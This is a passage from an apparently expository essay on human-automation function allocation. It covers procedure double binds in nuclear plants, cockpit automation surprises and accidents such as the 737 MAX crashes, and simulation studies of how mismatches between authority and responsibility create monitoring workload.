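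During an accident, an operator can rarely be certain whether a procedure fits. He may follow one that doesn't fit or adapt one unsuccessfully, and managers who punish one of these errors are likely to get more of the other. If he risks punishment for deviating, he will do it only when he is almost sure the procedure is wrong, so he will sometimes follow a bad procedure to the end. If he risks punishment for following by rote, he will deviate on weaker evidence, and some of his adaptations will fail.

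If managers punish only failed adaptations, the operator can safely follow the procedure every time and point to it if things go wrong, although the plant may suffer. If they punish only rote persistence, he can defend himself by showing that he tried to adapt. If they punish both, he has no choice that he knows to be safe, because whether he was right depends on facts that may emerge only later. A rule such as "follow the procedure unless it is wrong" has this effect if the operator answers for every mistake about which procedures are wrong.

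Operators can reduce both errors if they understand what the instructions are for. Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembled an electrical circuit. Those given only a list of steps made more errors than those whose instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. Assembling a circuit is much simpler than managing a reactor accident, but the result fits the nuclear studies. An operator who knows why a step is there is more likely to notice when it no longer serves its purpose and to find a substitute that does.

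Writing longer procedures is less promising. Woods and colleagues argue that organisations rarely have the resources to remove every ambiguity, and that wording elaborate enough for exceptional cases would make procedures harder to follow in ordinary ones. The National Academies panel thought newer emergency procedures seemed to be an improvement. Some were based on symptoms, so operators could respond to instrument readings, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the accident. Operators still often complained about the procedures' size and complexity. Some attempts to computerise procedures had also failed because users lost their place.

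### The goal conflict at Davis-Besse

Not every dilemma in a control room is a double bind. On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its main and auxiliary feedwater, according to the title of the regulator's report, as listed by the National Academies. In this type of reactor, feedwater carries heat away through the steam generators. A crew that loses it can try to restore the supply, or can release hot water from the reactor's own cooling circuit and pump in cold water to replace it. The second option protects the core but contaminates the inside of the containment building and may put the plant out of service for a long time. Waiting for the feedwater to return may avoid that damage, but the reactor heats up in the meantime.

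Woods and colleagues class Davis-Besse as a goal conflict, like the anaesthetist's decision about further tests, and trace the conflict to the work itself. Even a crew completely free to choose either method would have to weigh the safety of the core against the cost of contaminating the plant.

A goal conflict and a double bind can occur together. Woods and colleagues describe Hirschhorn's plant partly as a conflict between goals, since the workers had to get the work done and follow the procedures exactly. It was also a double bind, rather than just a hard choice, because the workers had no authority to decide which goal came first.

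### The case for strict procedures

A strict procedure can help people who face conflicting goals. If a rule requires the crew to start emergency cooling once the temperature passes a certain point, they do not have to weigh the reactor's safety against the company's losses while the temperature rises. A manager also cannot easily blame them for the cost. The rule takes away their discretion but protects them if the organisation accepts compliance as a defence.

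Procedures also let people rely on each other. Clarke and colleagues point out that plans exist to coordinate the work of different people. An electrician repairing a cable needs to know that a colleague in another room has cut the power as the procedure requires. Even a clever improvisation by the colleague could kill the electrician simply because he didn't know about it. In the roughing mill, by contrast, operators who overrode the computer could often see the finishing mill or speak to its crew over a microphone.

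Another reason for strictness is that people often adapt badly. Failed adaptation was one of the two kinds of error in the nuclear studies, and the moderately skilled mill operators sometimes overrode the computer without knowing enough. Some failures also leave no time for thought. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, she thought that thoroughly practised responses could give the operator time to work out what was wrong.

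In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) say there is ample evidence that breaking the rules can be safer than keeping them, particularly in non-standard situations. They argue that procedures describe work as someone has imagined it, which always differs from the work people actually do. But operators can benefit from departing from procedures only if they recognise that a situation is non-standard and know what to do instead. The argument therefore supports giving discretion to experts more than giving it to everyone.

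Woods and colleagues thought that an organisation could not depend only on planned routines, or only on people's ability to adapt, however much it invested in either. They recommended designing work so that the two fit together, and cited mission control during the Apollo moon programme as a good example.

When a plant requires workers to follow procedures word for word, its managers will struggle to learn where workers need more discretion. Workers have good reason to hide deviations that succeed, while those that fail are more likely to be discovered. The plant's records will then make deviating look more dangerous than it is, and managers who trust those records may make the rule stricter.

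## How cockpit automation separated flying from answering for the flight

Airline captains, like nuclear operators, hold personal licences and work with both written procedures and automatic controls. The law is unusually clear about who answers for their work. The American rule gives the pilot in command responsibility and final authority. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break other flight rules as far as the emergency demands, and the regulator may later ask for a written report. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not".

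In a cockpit with little automation, the flying that a captain answers for but doesn't do herself is mainly the co-pilot's. She can watch his hands, ask what he intends and take the controls back. When computers began to do most of the flying in the 1980s, the captain still answered for the flight, but she had more trouble seeing what was flying the aircraft and why.

### What the computers took over

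Autopilots could hold a heading or an altitude long before the flight management computer arrived on airliners such as the Boeing 767 in 1982, and some jets already had autothrottles, which move the engine levers to keep a chosen speed or thrust. The flight management computer stores the whole route and passes one target after another to the autopilot and autothrottle. The Airbus A320, in service from 1988, added envelope protection. Its computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces and stop the aircraft from flying too slowly, banking too steeply or otherwise leaving its safe range.

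Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how flight management works on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit with a small screen. They can also dial single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, into a separate panel. They then choose a mode, which determines which targets the aircraft follows and how it reaches them. Pilots can change altitude in at least five ways. In the most automated mode for climbs and descents, the computer calculates a vertical path and follows it without further instructions. In simpler modes, the aircraft reaches one dialled value and holds it until a pilot changes something.

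Modes can also change without a command from the pilot. If a pilot selects a rate of climb that would make the aircraft too slow, the system abandons that rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. The aircraft is then no longer doing what the pilot last asked for, and the cockpit displays may make the change hard to notice.

The captain still chooses the targets, but her ability to redirect the aircraft depends on knowing which mode is active and what it will do next.

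### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that pilots and instructors described this automation as strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time was short. It is strong because it can carry out long sequences of actions and change the aircraft's path without a new instruction. It is silent because it gives the crew little sense of what it is doing or how close it is to its limits.

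An autopilot can hide a problem from the crew by correcting for it silently. If ice forms on one wing, for example, the aircraft tends to roll, and the autopilot moves the controls further and further the other way. The flight looks normal until the autopilot can move the controls no further, and the crew then suddenly has to keep the aircraft from rolling over. A human co-pilot would probably have said much earlier that the aircraft was getting hard to hold.

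Automation is hard to direct when the crew can see that one part of its work is wrong but cannot correct that part alone. Woods and Sarter warned that users of such automation "remain powerless to influence it in any way other than through manual takeover". Woods had described the same all-or-nothing choice in his example of an imagined computer consultant. A pilot may have to make that choice within seconds and, after taking over, do the whole job by hand while the situation is already getting worse.

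Pilots who lose track of the active mode can give an instruction meant for a different one. On one airliner of the period, pilots entered rate of descent and angle of descent through the same display, where the two looked almost alike. At an approach speed of 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees is a descent of about 620 feet a minute. A pilot who means 2.5 degrees but gets 2,500 feet a minute descends about four times as fast as intended.

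An Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990 partly because it was in a mode the crew had not meant to select. In this mode, called open descent, the engines idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pitching down. A pilot could select it directly, but it also came on if he dialled in a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods think the pilot at Bangalore did not realise he was that close, and so had no reason to check for a change of mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

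Events like this usually begin with what Woods and Sarter call an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. They found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback. Crews generally noticed the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which could leave them little time to recover.

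Manufacturers and researchers drew different lessons from this. FlightGlobal quoted Eddie Racca, who managed the human-factors group at Airbus, as saying that pilots did not realise the "core importance" of the display that shows the active modes, which suggests a need for better training. A pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes could always go unnoticed "unless you stare at it", and they concluded that telling crews to look harder would not generally work. They wanted displays that showed what the automation was about to do.

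### How well pilots understood the automation

Sarter and Woods first surveyed pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. They sent 887 questionnaires and got 135 back, from pilots with an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had had trouble with the automation were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages may be too high for the airline as a whole.

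The incidents the pilots described are more informative. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. Six other pilots reported being unable to leave the automatic approach mode when they needed to. One crew, told to turn away at once, tried two other modes without success, then turned the automatic systems off.

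Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon mastered the routine tasks, but in the later sessions they still had trouble explaining how the parts of the system affected each other, or applying what they knew to an unusual situation.

In the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The researchers also included questions and failures to reveal gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

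Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how he would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the engines towards takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. When asked about it directly, three of them realised what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back "just in case". Of the four who included the step, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

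| Test of the pilots' understanding | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 included disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 predicted both |
| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Leave the approach mode after it has captured the landing path | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

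The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the indications had disappeared. After the session, some said they had not known about the gaps in their knowledge. One said, "I just never thought about this situation."

These results show that a licensed, experienced pilot may be unable to use authority he formally has. He is allowed to abandon a takeoff, and the disconnect switch works, but he may not know that he needs to use it. The evidence is limited because the pilots described an abandoned takeoff rather than performing one, and in a real cockpit some would have felt the levers move and held them back. The study also covered only 20 volunteers and one type of aircraft, and it did not test whether anyone blamed pilots for gaps in their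 knowledge.

The problem persisted in later aircraft. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) found mode errors and automation surprises in a full simulation of flights on the more automated A320. They also found more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected each other more.

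Training time was shrinking, and managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a basic set of modes and left them to learn the rest in service, so pilots met the hardest parts of the system on their own. One piece of advice about the automation was that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". That helps only if the pilot can fly well by hand. At a discussion reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to recover from any malfunction by flying manually, but normally requires them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

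### Billings's premise

Billings, a physician who worked on aviation safety at NASA, told designers in a 1991 memorandum what he thought effective authority required. He argued that to stay in command of a flight they answer for, pilots must be actively involved, adequately informed, and able to monitor the automation, which they can do only if it behaves predictably.

The premise therefore requires much more than an off switch. The 737-300's autothrottle had one, but most of the pilots in the experiment did not understand the system well enough to know when to use it. By Billings's standard, the design and the training were already inadequate before the pilots made any mistake.

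His argument describes what pilots need if the law continues to hold them responsible. Someone who wanted to give machines more power could accept it and propose that manufacturers be held responsible for the result. The argument also does not prove that flights are safer when pilots have final authority, and the two largest makers of airliners have taken different views on that.

### Hard limits and soft limits

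Airbus has built hard limits into its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320. When the computers are working normally, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank no further than 67 degrees. If he pulls it fully back, the aircraft pitches up as far as it can without stalling or exceeding a load of 2.5 times gravity. Boeing gave the 777, which entered service in 1995, soft limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by using more force. The 777 resembles Inagaki and Sheridan's car that stiffens the steering wheel, while the Airbus airliners resemble their car that does not respond to it.

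Hard limits help a pilot who has to maneuver sharply. If a warning sounds because a mountain is ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and hold it there, and the computers will keep the plane just short of a stall. Without such limits, the pilot has to judge that point himself and may pull too little or too much. But a pilot who can override a protection may do so with disastrous results. Near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop responded to a stall warning by pulling back. A device then pushed the control column forward to prevent the stall, and he pulled against it. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

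Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that a damaged aircraft is better than a lost one. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control from 41,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered at about five times the force of gravity, twice the Airbus limit, and landed the aircraft in San Francisco with its wings permanently bent. But a gentler recovery might also have saved it.

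Computers can also set the limit wrongly. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing away from Bilbao. The computers calculated from their readings that the aircraft was about to stall, so they put the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick well back. They consulted engineers on the ground and then switched off part of the air data system, which removed the protection. This way round the hard limit was not obvious, but the crew had enough height to look for it.

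A hard limit takes away some of the captain's effective authority while leaving her legally in charge. This is reasonable if she would almost never need to exceed the limit and might often do so by mistake. It becomes a double bind if the limit is wrong, she cannot get past it in time, and she still answers for the result. It is hard to tell from accident records which policy is safer, because modern airliners rarely crash and the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

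### SAS 751: a function the crew had never heard of

Three accidents show different ways a crew can lose effective authority. Applying the double bind to them is an interpretation. The official investigators found that automation was only one of several causes of each accident.

Scandinavian Airlines Flight 751 left Stockholm on December 27, 1991 with clear ice on its wings. As the McDonnell Douglas MD-81 lifted off, the ice broke away and went into both rear engines, damaging their fan blades. About 25 seconds later, the right engine began to surge, which means that the airflow through it repeatedly broke down, causing loud bangs and heavy vibration. A pilot can often stop a surge by reducing thrust.

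The captain pulled the right throttle back somewhat, but the surging went on. A function called automatic thrust restoration had begun to increase the throttle settings without the crew's knowledge. Its designers meant it for takeoffs at reduced power, so that if one engine failed, the aircraft would have enough thrust to keep climbing. Here it put more strain on engines that were already damaged. Both engines failed within 80 seconds of takeoff. The captain brought the aircraft down in a field, where it broke into three pieces, and all 129 people on board survived.

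The Swedish investigators blamed the accident mainly on the airline's instructions and routines, which had not ensured that staff removed the ice. They named two contributing causes. SAS had not trained its pilots to recognise and stop an engine surge, and nobody at the airline knew about automatic thrust restoration. The manufacturer's manuals described it, and the investigators thought SAS should have noticed.

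The captain's throttles worked, and he could have held them back if he had known to, but he had no reason to suspect that something else was moving them. The 737-300 pilots in the simulator at least knew that their aircraft had an autothrottle. The captain's case is an incomplete double bind, because it shows the loss of authority much more clearly than the exposure to blame. The public praised him for the landing.

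### China Airlines 140: pilot and autopilot in opposition

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automatic systems to abandon the landing and climb. The thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off. The captain told him to cancel the go-around mode, but it stayed on, and the crew then engaged the autopilot.

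The first officer was now trying to land while the autopilot was set to climb. He pushed the control column forward, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot countered by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevators are attached. The harder he pushed, the further the autopilot moved the stabiliser in the opposite direction.

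On many aircraft, a firm push on the column disconnects the autopilot. Airbus had disabled this feature on the A300-600 in go-around mode to prevent an accidental knock from disconnecting the autopilot near the ground. The crew disconnected it after about half a minute, but by then the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit, where it stayed. A separate protection against stalling then increased the thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over but could not lower the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

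This crew knew that the go-around mode was on, since the captain mentioned it more than once. They also had a disconnect button. But the first officer overrode the machine in the most natural way, by pushing against it, and in this mode that made things worse. The pilots got no direct warning that the stabiliser was moving so far out of position.

The Japanese investigators also found that the crew did not understand the automatic flight system well enough, that the manual described it unclearly, and that the captain took over too late. In 1993, Airbus had recommended a modification that would have let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the column. The change was not compulsory, and China Airlines had not yet made it. Several people could therefore have prevented the accident, including the first officer, who triggered the lever by mistake.

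### The Boeing 737 MAX: a diagnosis against the clock

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high relative to the airflow. To make it feel like the previous model, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one airflow sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

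On October 29, 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, follows the flight from the pilots' point of view. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued throughout the flight. Within seconds, alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude on his side disagreed with those on the first officer's. The 737 has separate instruments and computers for each side, and the crew must work out which to believe. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer had trouble finding it.

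The pilots were already confused before MCAS did anything. It could operate only with the flaps up, so the crew unknowingly enabled it when they raised the flaps, as pilots normally do after takeoff. It then began to push the nose down.

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the column, which triggered a switch that cut off the electric motor. The MAX still had the switch, but Boeing designed the system to bypass it while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to act when a pilot was pulling back and the switch would have stopped it. Pulling back would stop the stabiliser if the autopilot was at fault but not if MCAS was, and the pilots could not tell which system was moving it. Barshi and colleagues point out that the aircraft's behaviour would have seemed unpredictable to the crew even though its designers could predict it completely.

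The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations by trimming the nose back up each time with a thumb switch. He never mentioned this, and he may not have been fully aware of it. Then he asked the first officer to take the controls, perhaps so that he could look for the fault. The first officer did not trim back enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

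A different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the night before. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. So a crew could stop MCAS without knowing it existed. But Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds, and had not properly accounted for the other alarms a failed sensor would set off.

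After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots to switch off the electric trim if the stabiliser kept moving without their input. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on March 10, 2019, after another sensor failure. By then MCAS had pushed the nose down, and they had to raise it by turning a wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel. They switched the electric trim back on. This also reactivated MCAS, which put the aircraft into its final dive. All 157 people on board died.

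This is the closest of the three accidents to a double bind. With the electric trim off, the Ethiopian pilots were not strong enough to level the aircraft, and with it on, they had to counteract MCAS. They might have escaped by slowing down earlier, or by using the thumb switch for longer before turning off the electric trim. Those choices were much easier to identify afterwards than in a shaking cockpit within six minutes of takeoff.

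Other causes mattered in both crashes. The Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air plane's sensor, that maintenance staff had missed the error, and that the previous crew had left important details out of their report. They also criticised how the pilots worked together. The Ethiopian investigators attributed their crash mainly to MCAS, and their American and French counterparts objected that the report did not adequately examine the crew's performance.

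The MAX also complicates the comparison between Airbus and Boeing. Boeing had long favoured letting pilots override the computers, and MAX pilots could override MCAS every time it activated. But MCAS started again a few seconds later for as long as the false reading continued. A pilot who has to override a system more than 20 times, without knowing what it is, has much less control than Boeing's policy implies.

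### When an automatic takeover saves the pilot

Accident reports are a biased sample of automatic takeovers, because successful takeovers seldom lead to a public investigation. Fighter aircraft provide a clear example of successful ones. In a hard turn, blood can drain from a pilot's head and leave him unconscious for several seconds while the aircraft dives towards the ground. Older systems could only warn him. In Inagaki and Sheridan's calculation, the value of a warning depends on the probability that the person will act on it, and for an unconscious pilot that probability is zero.

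The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground collision avoidance system to its F-16s in 2014. The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived at over 600 knots while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student woke up and flew home. By the early 2020s, the system had saved at least ten pilots.

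Its engineers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. It therefore intervenes only about a second and a half before the last moment at which it could still avoid the ground, by which time an alert pilot would normally have acted. The pilot can also override it with a switch on the stick.

The system takes over the flying for a few seconds without weakening a conscious pilot's effective authority, and it gives an unconscious pilot a chance to regain his. MCAS also acted without the pilots' approval, but it did so repeatedly, based on a single sensor, while they were awake and trying to climb. Collision avoidance is easier in one respect, because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground and so the pilot's intention is seldom in doubt. At Nagoya, the autopilot was set to climb when the first officer wanted to land.

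## How answering for another agent's task creates monitoring work

A captain who answers for what her aircraft's computers do has to keep checking on them, which she would not have to do if she did the job herself. Suppose an air traffic controller sends a new altitude directly to the flight management computer over a data link, without speaking to the crew. The computer accepts the altitude and begins the descent, so it now has the authority to execute the task, but the captain is still responsible for the outcome. She has to find out what the controller sent, check that the computer has the right figure, and then watch the descent for signs of trouble. She must also stay ready to take over, so she can't start anything else that she couldn't drop.

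A list of who does what would show only that the captain no longer talks to the controller or sets the altitude. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), whose terms Ijtsma and colleagues use, call the work needed to reach the goal "taskwork" and the work needed to coordinate the agents "teamwork". The taskwork of turning, slowing and descending the aircraft has to be done however the designers divide it, but the teamwork depends on that division. Monitoring is the part of the teamwork that comes from a mismatch between responsibility and authority.

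Managers also have to check the work they delegate, but a human subordinate usually helps by worrying about the result and asking for advice when something looks odd. Johnson points out that automation has no such sense of responsibility. It may also stop working properly outside the conditions its designers planned for, whereas a person would generally keep trying. The captain therefore has to watch for situations the computer can't handle as well as for mistakes in what it does.

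It is unclear how much work monitoring involves. A captain could check only the result, such as whether the aircraft is at the right altitude. She could also check the route, the wind data and the calculations, which comes close to doing the computer's job alongside it. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer who studies this problem, found little research on which of these checks people make when they monitor. Checking only the result may take a second or two, but it reveals an error only once the aircraft has begun to go wrong. The fuller check could give an earlier warning, but it takes much longer, and if Bainbridge was right, people often can't do it at the computer's speed.

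### Counting the mismatches

Johnson's project for NASA at Georgia Tech, which Pritchett originally led, compared function allocations by counting mismatches. The analyst lists the functions in an operation and notes which agent executes each one and which agent is responsible for its outcome. A mismatch is a function for which these two agents differ. If a pilot is responsible for ten functions and the automation executes three of them, there are three mismatches.

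An analyst can make this count from a design on paper. The project's other measure is the number and total duration of the monitoring actions that the mismatches create. This measure also requires a simulation, because how often a pilot needs to check depends on what the aircraft is doing.

For example, one version of the simulated pilot decided when to check progress towards the next waypoint, a fixed point on the route, by dividing the distance to it by the aircraft's maximum speed. This gives the earliest time the aircraft could arrive. Suppose the waypoint is 10 nautical miles away and the aircraft is flying at 240 knots, with a maximum speed of 300. The pilot checks again after 120 seconds, when 2 miles remain, then after another 24 seconds and another 5 or so. The checks become more frequent just before the waypoint, where the aircraft may also have to turn or slow down.

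The count of mismatches is cruder. It gives the same weight to a function that needs one glance as to one that needs constant attention. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work, since splitting one mismatched function into two adds a mismatch without changing anything in the cockpit. It is therefore most useful for comparing arrangements described with the same list of functions.

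### Four ways to share an arrival

Georgia Tech researchers simulated a Boeing 747-400 flying from 31,000 feet almost to the runway at Los Angeles. They compared four ways of dividing the work between one pilot and the automation. The autopilot moved the controls in all four, even the one the researchers called mostly manual. Airlines did not yet use the most automated arrangement, in which air traffic controllers' instructions went directly to the flight management computer.

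| Arrangement | How instructions reach the automation | Mismatched functions | Average pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Controllers send them directly to the computer, and the pilot confirms them. | 3: vertical profile, waypoints, communication with controllers | 543 |
| Mostly automated | The pilot receives them and programs the computer. | 2: vertical profile, waypoints | 544 |
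| Mixed | The pilot sets altitude and speed on a panel, and the computer follows the route. | 1: waypoints | 902 |
| Mostly manual | The pilot sets altitude, speed and heading on the panel. | 0 | 773 |

The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, combining ten versions of the flight with three styles of working and three limits on how many actions the pilot could handle at once. The ten versions were a normal arrival and three variants each of a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. The averages in the table come from the 30 runs per arrangement in which the limit was 50, effectively no limit.

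The pilot had significantly fewer actions in the two more automated arrangements than in the mixed one. The totals varied so much between runs that neither automated arrangement differed significantly from the mostly manual one, even with a gap of about 30% (543 actions against 773). The total time the actions took differed significantly only between the highly automated arrangement, at about 1,607 seconds, and the mixed one, at 2,396. A normal arrival lasted about 1,660 seconds, so a pilot in the mixed arrangement would often have had to do several things at once.

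Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the pilot's workload without reducing it. The change is clear, since monitoring made up most of the pilot's work in the two more automated arrangements. The claim that total workload did not fall is weaker, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. The variation between runs also came from conditions the researchers chose rather than from a sample of different pilots, so the significance tests are weak evidence of how real crews would differ.

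The mixed arrangement had only one mismatch but gave the pilot the most work. The pilot had to enter altitudes and speeds, as in the mostly manual arrangement, and monitor the computer's handling of the route, as in the mostly automated one. Mismatches therefore show where a design creates extra monitoring, but their number is a poor guide to how busy the pilot will be.

### When the pilot stops monitoring

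The three styles of working came from Hollnagel's theory of how people control what they do. A strategic pilot looks ahead and checks for problems that might develop. A tactical pilot follows a regular scan of the instruments. An opportunistic pilot deals with whatever seems most pressing and tries to get the job done.

The strategic and tactical pilots carried out the monitoring that the mismatches required, and the opportunistic pilot dropped it. Even the strategic pilot dropped monitoring when the researchers limited how many actions he could handle at once, to as few as three. The mismatches remained, so the pilot was still responsible for functions that he had stopped checking. The more automated arrangements had more of these functions, and in the highly automated one they included the instructions from air traffic control.

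This is the study's most important result for the double bind, but the researchers partly built it into the model by defining the opportunistic pilot as someone who made only the most essential checks and by usually giving monitoring a lower priority than other work. The simulation therefore shows only what happens if busy pilots give up monitoring first. That assumption is plausible, since a missed check usually has no immediate effect, while an unanswered radio call does.

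The late-descent runs suggest that pilots can perform worse when they don't look ahead. In these runs, the controller cleared the aircraft to descend about two to three and a half minutes later than planned. In the two more automated arrangements, the computer kept to a preset maximum rate of descent, and the researchers assumed that the pilot did not notice this limit. The aircraft in these arrangements spent an average of over 600 seconds more than 400 feet from its planned path, compared with about 435 seconds in the other two. A strategic pilot, who realised that the clearance was overdue and slowed down in advance, broke significantly fewer altitude and speed restrictions than the other pilots using the same automation.

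The tailwind runs gave the opposite ranking. The two arrangements with more mismatches kept to the restrictions better, because the computer continually corrected for the wind, while a pilot setting targets on the panel could correct only now and then. Removing a mismatch by giving a task back to the pilot can therefore make the flight worse. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a journal article on the same approach, lists eight issues to measure, including mismatches, workload and mission performance, and recommends examining them together because they may trade off against each other.

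### Whether a certified autopilot can be responsible

The mostly manual arrangement has no mismatches only because the researchers assumed that certified automation was itself responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed. Certification is evidence that a system can do these tasks safely, but it gives a regulator no one new to hold accountable during the flight.

If the pilot answers for these three functions too, the counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The differences between the arrangements stay the same, but every arrangement now has mismatches. This also changes the finding about dropped monitoring. The opportunistic pilot kept checking altitude and descent speed because they told him when to do other things, such as lower the flaps. In the two more automated arrangements, the researchers did not attribute these checks to a mismatch, but they would have to do so if the pilot were responsible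 for vertical speed and airspeed. He would then have dropped much, but not all, of the monitoring that mismatches required.

Pritchett has since taken a much narrower view, counting only two significant systems on an airliner as fully automated: the computers that turn the pilot's movements of the stick into movements of the control surfaces, and the digital controllers that run the engines. Pilots can't intervene in how these systems work during a flight, so their only real choice is to refuse to take off if something seems wrong beforehand. She puts the autopilot among the systems that a responsible person has to monitor constantly.

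### Three crews and a controller at Schiphol

In the Georgia Tech study, responsibility stayed almost the same while the researchers changed who did the work. Ijtsma and colleagues varied the two independently in a simulation of three aircraft approaching one runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Two aircraft came from the east, 60 seconds apart, and the third came from the west and had to merge with them. The agents were the three flight crews and one air traffic controller.

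The researchers divided the work into eight groups of tasks, such as controlling speed and managing the route. They combined five ways of dividing the execution of these tasks between air and ground with five ways of dividing the responsibility, which made 25 combinations. In five of these, whoever executed a task also answered for it. At one extreme, the crews executed all eight groups and the controller answered for them all.

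Whenever one agent executed an action that another was responsible for, the simulation gave the responsible agent a monitoring action. Each agent's total load, from both executing and monitoring, depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it executed.

Suppose an aircraft's arrival takes 100 actions, and each action needs one check if the person responsible for it is not the one who carries it out. An air traffic controller who carries out and answers for everything has 100 actions to perform. If the flight crews carry out the actions but he still answers for them, the crews have 100 actions to perform and he has 100 to check. Delegation has doubled the team's work without reducing his. His workload falls only if responsibility moves to the crews as well.

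A mismatch between authority and responsibility in even one group of tasks could create extra monitoring work. In one combination, the crews controlled their own speed but the controller answered for it, while whoever carried out each of the other tasks also answered for it. The controller had three bursts of heavy monitoring, one of them at the end of a period when he was already busy with his own tasks. A designer who looked only at his average workload could miss these bursts.

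Monitoring also requires information. A controller who answers for an aircraft's speed has to know that speed, and perhaps also the speed its crew is aiming for. More information was exchanged for monitoring as mismatches increased between who answered for a task and who carried it out. The tasks themselves required the most exchange when air and ground shared the execution about equally, because each side then needed facts that the other had produced. An even division of labour can therefore require a lot of communication even if each side answers only for the tasks it carries out.

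Ijtsma and colleagues deliberately simulated perfect people, who acted at once, never made mistakes and checked every action as it happened. If a perfect controller has too much to do at some point, a real one will too, and better training will not solve the problem. But an arrangement that a perfect controller can manage may still be too much for a real one.

The monitoring actions were also only placeholders. They recorded that a check was needed, but not what the controller would look at or how long the check would take. A real controller might check ten actions with one glance at the radar screen, or spend a minute resolving a single discrepancy. The simulation is therefore better at showing when monitoring will be needed and who will have to do it than how much effort it will take.

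### Robots on a spacewalk

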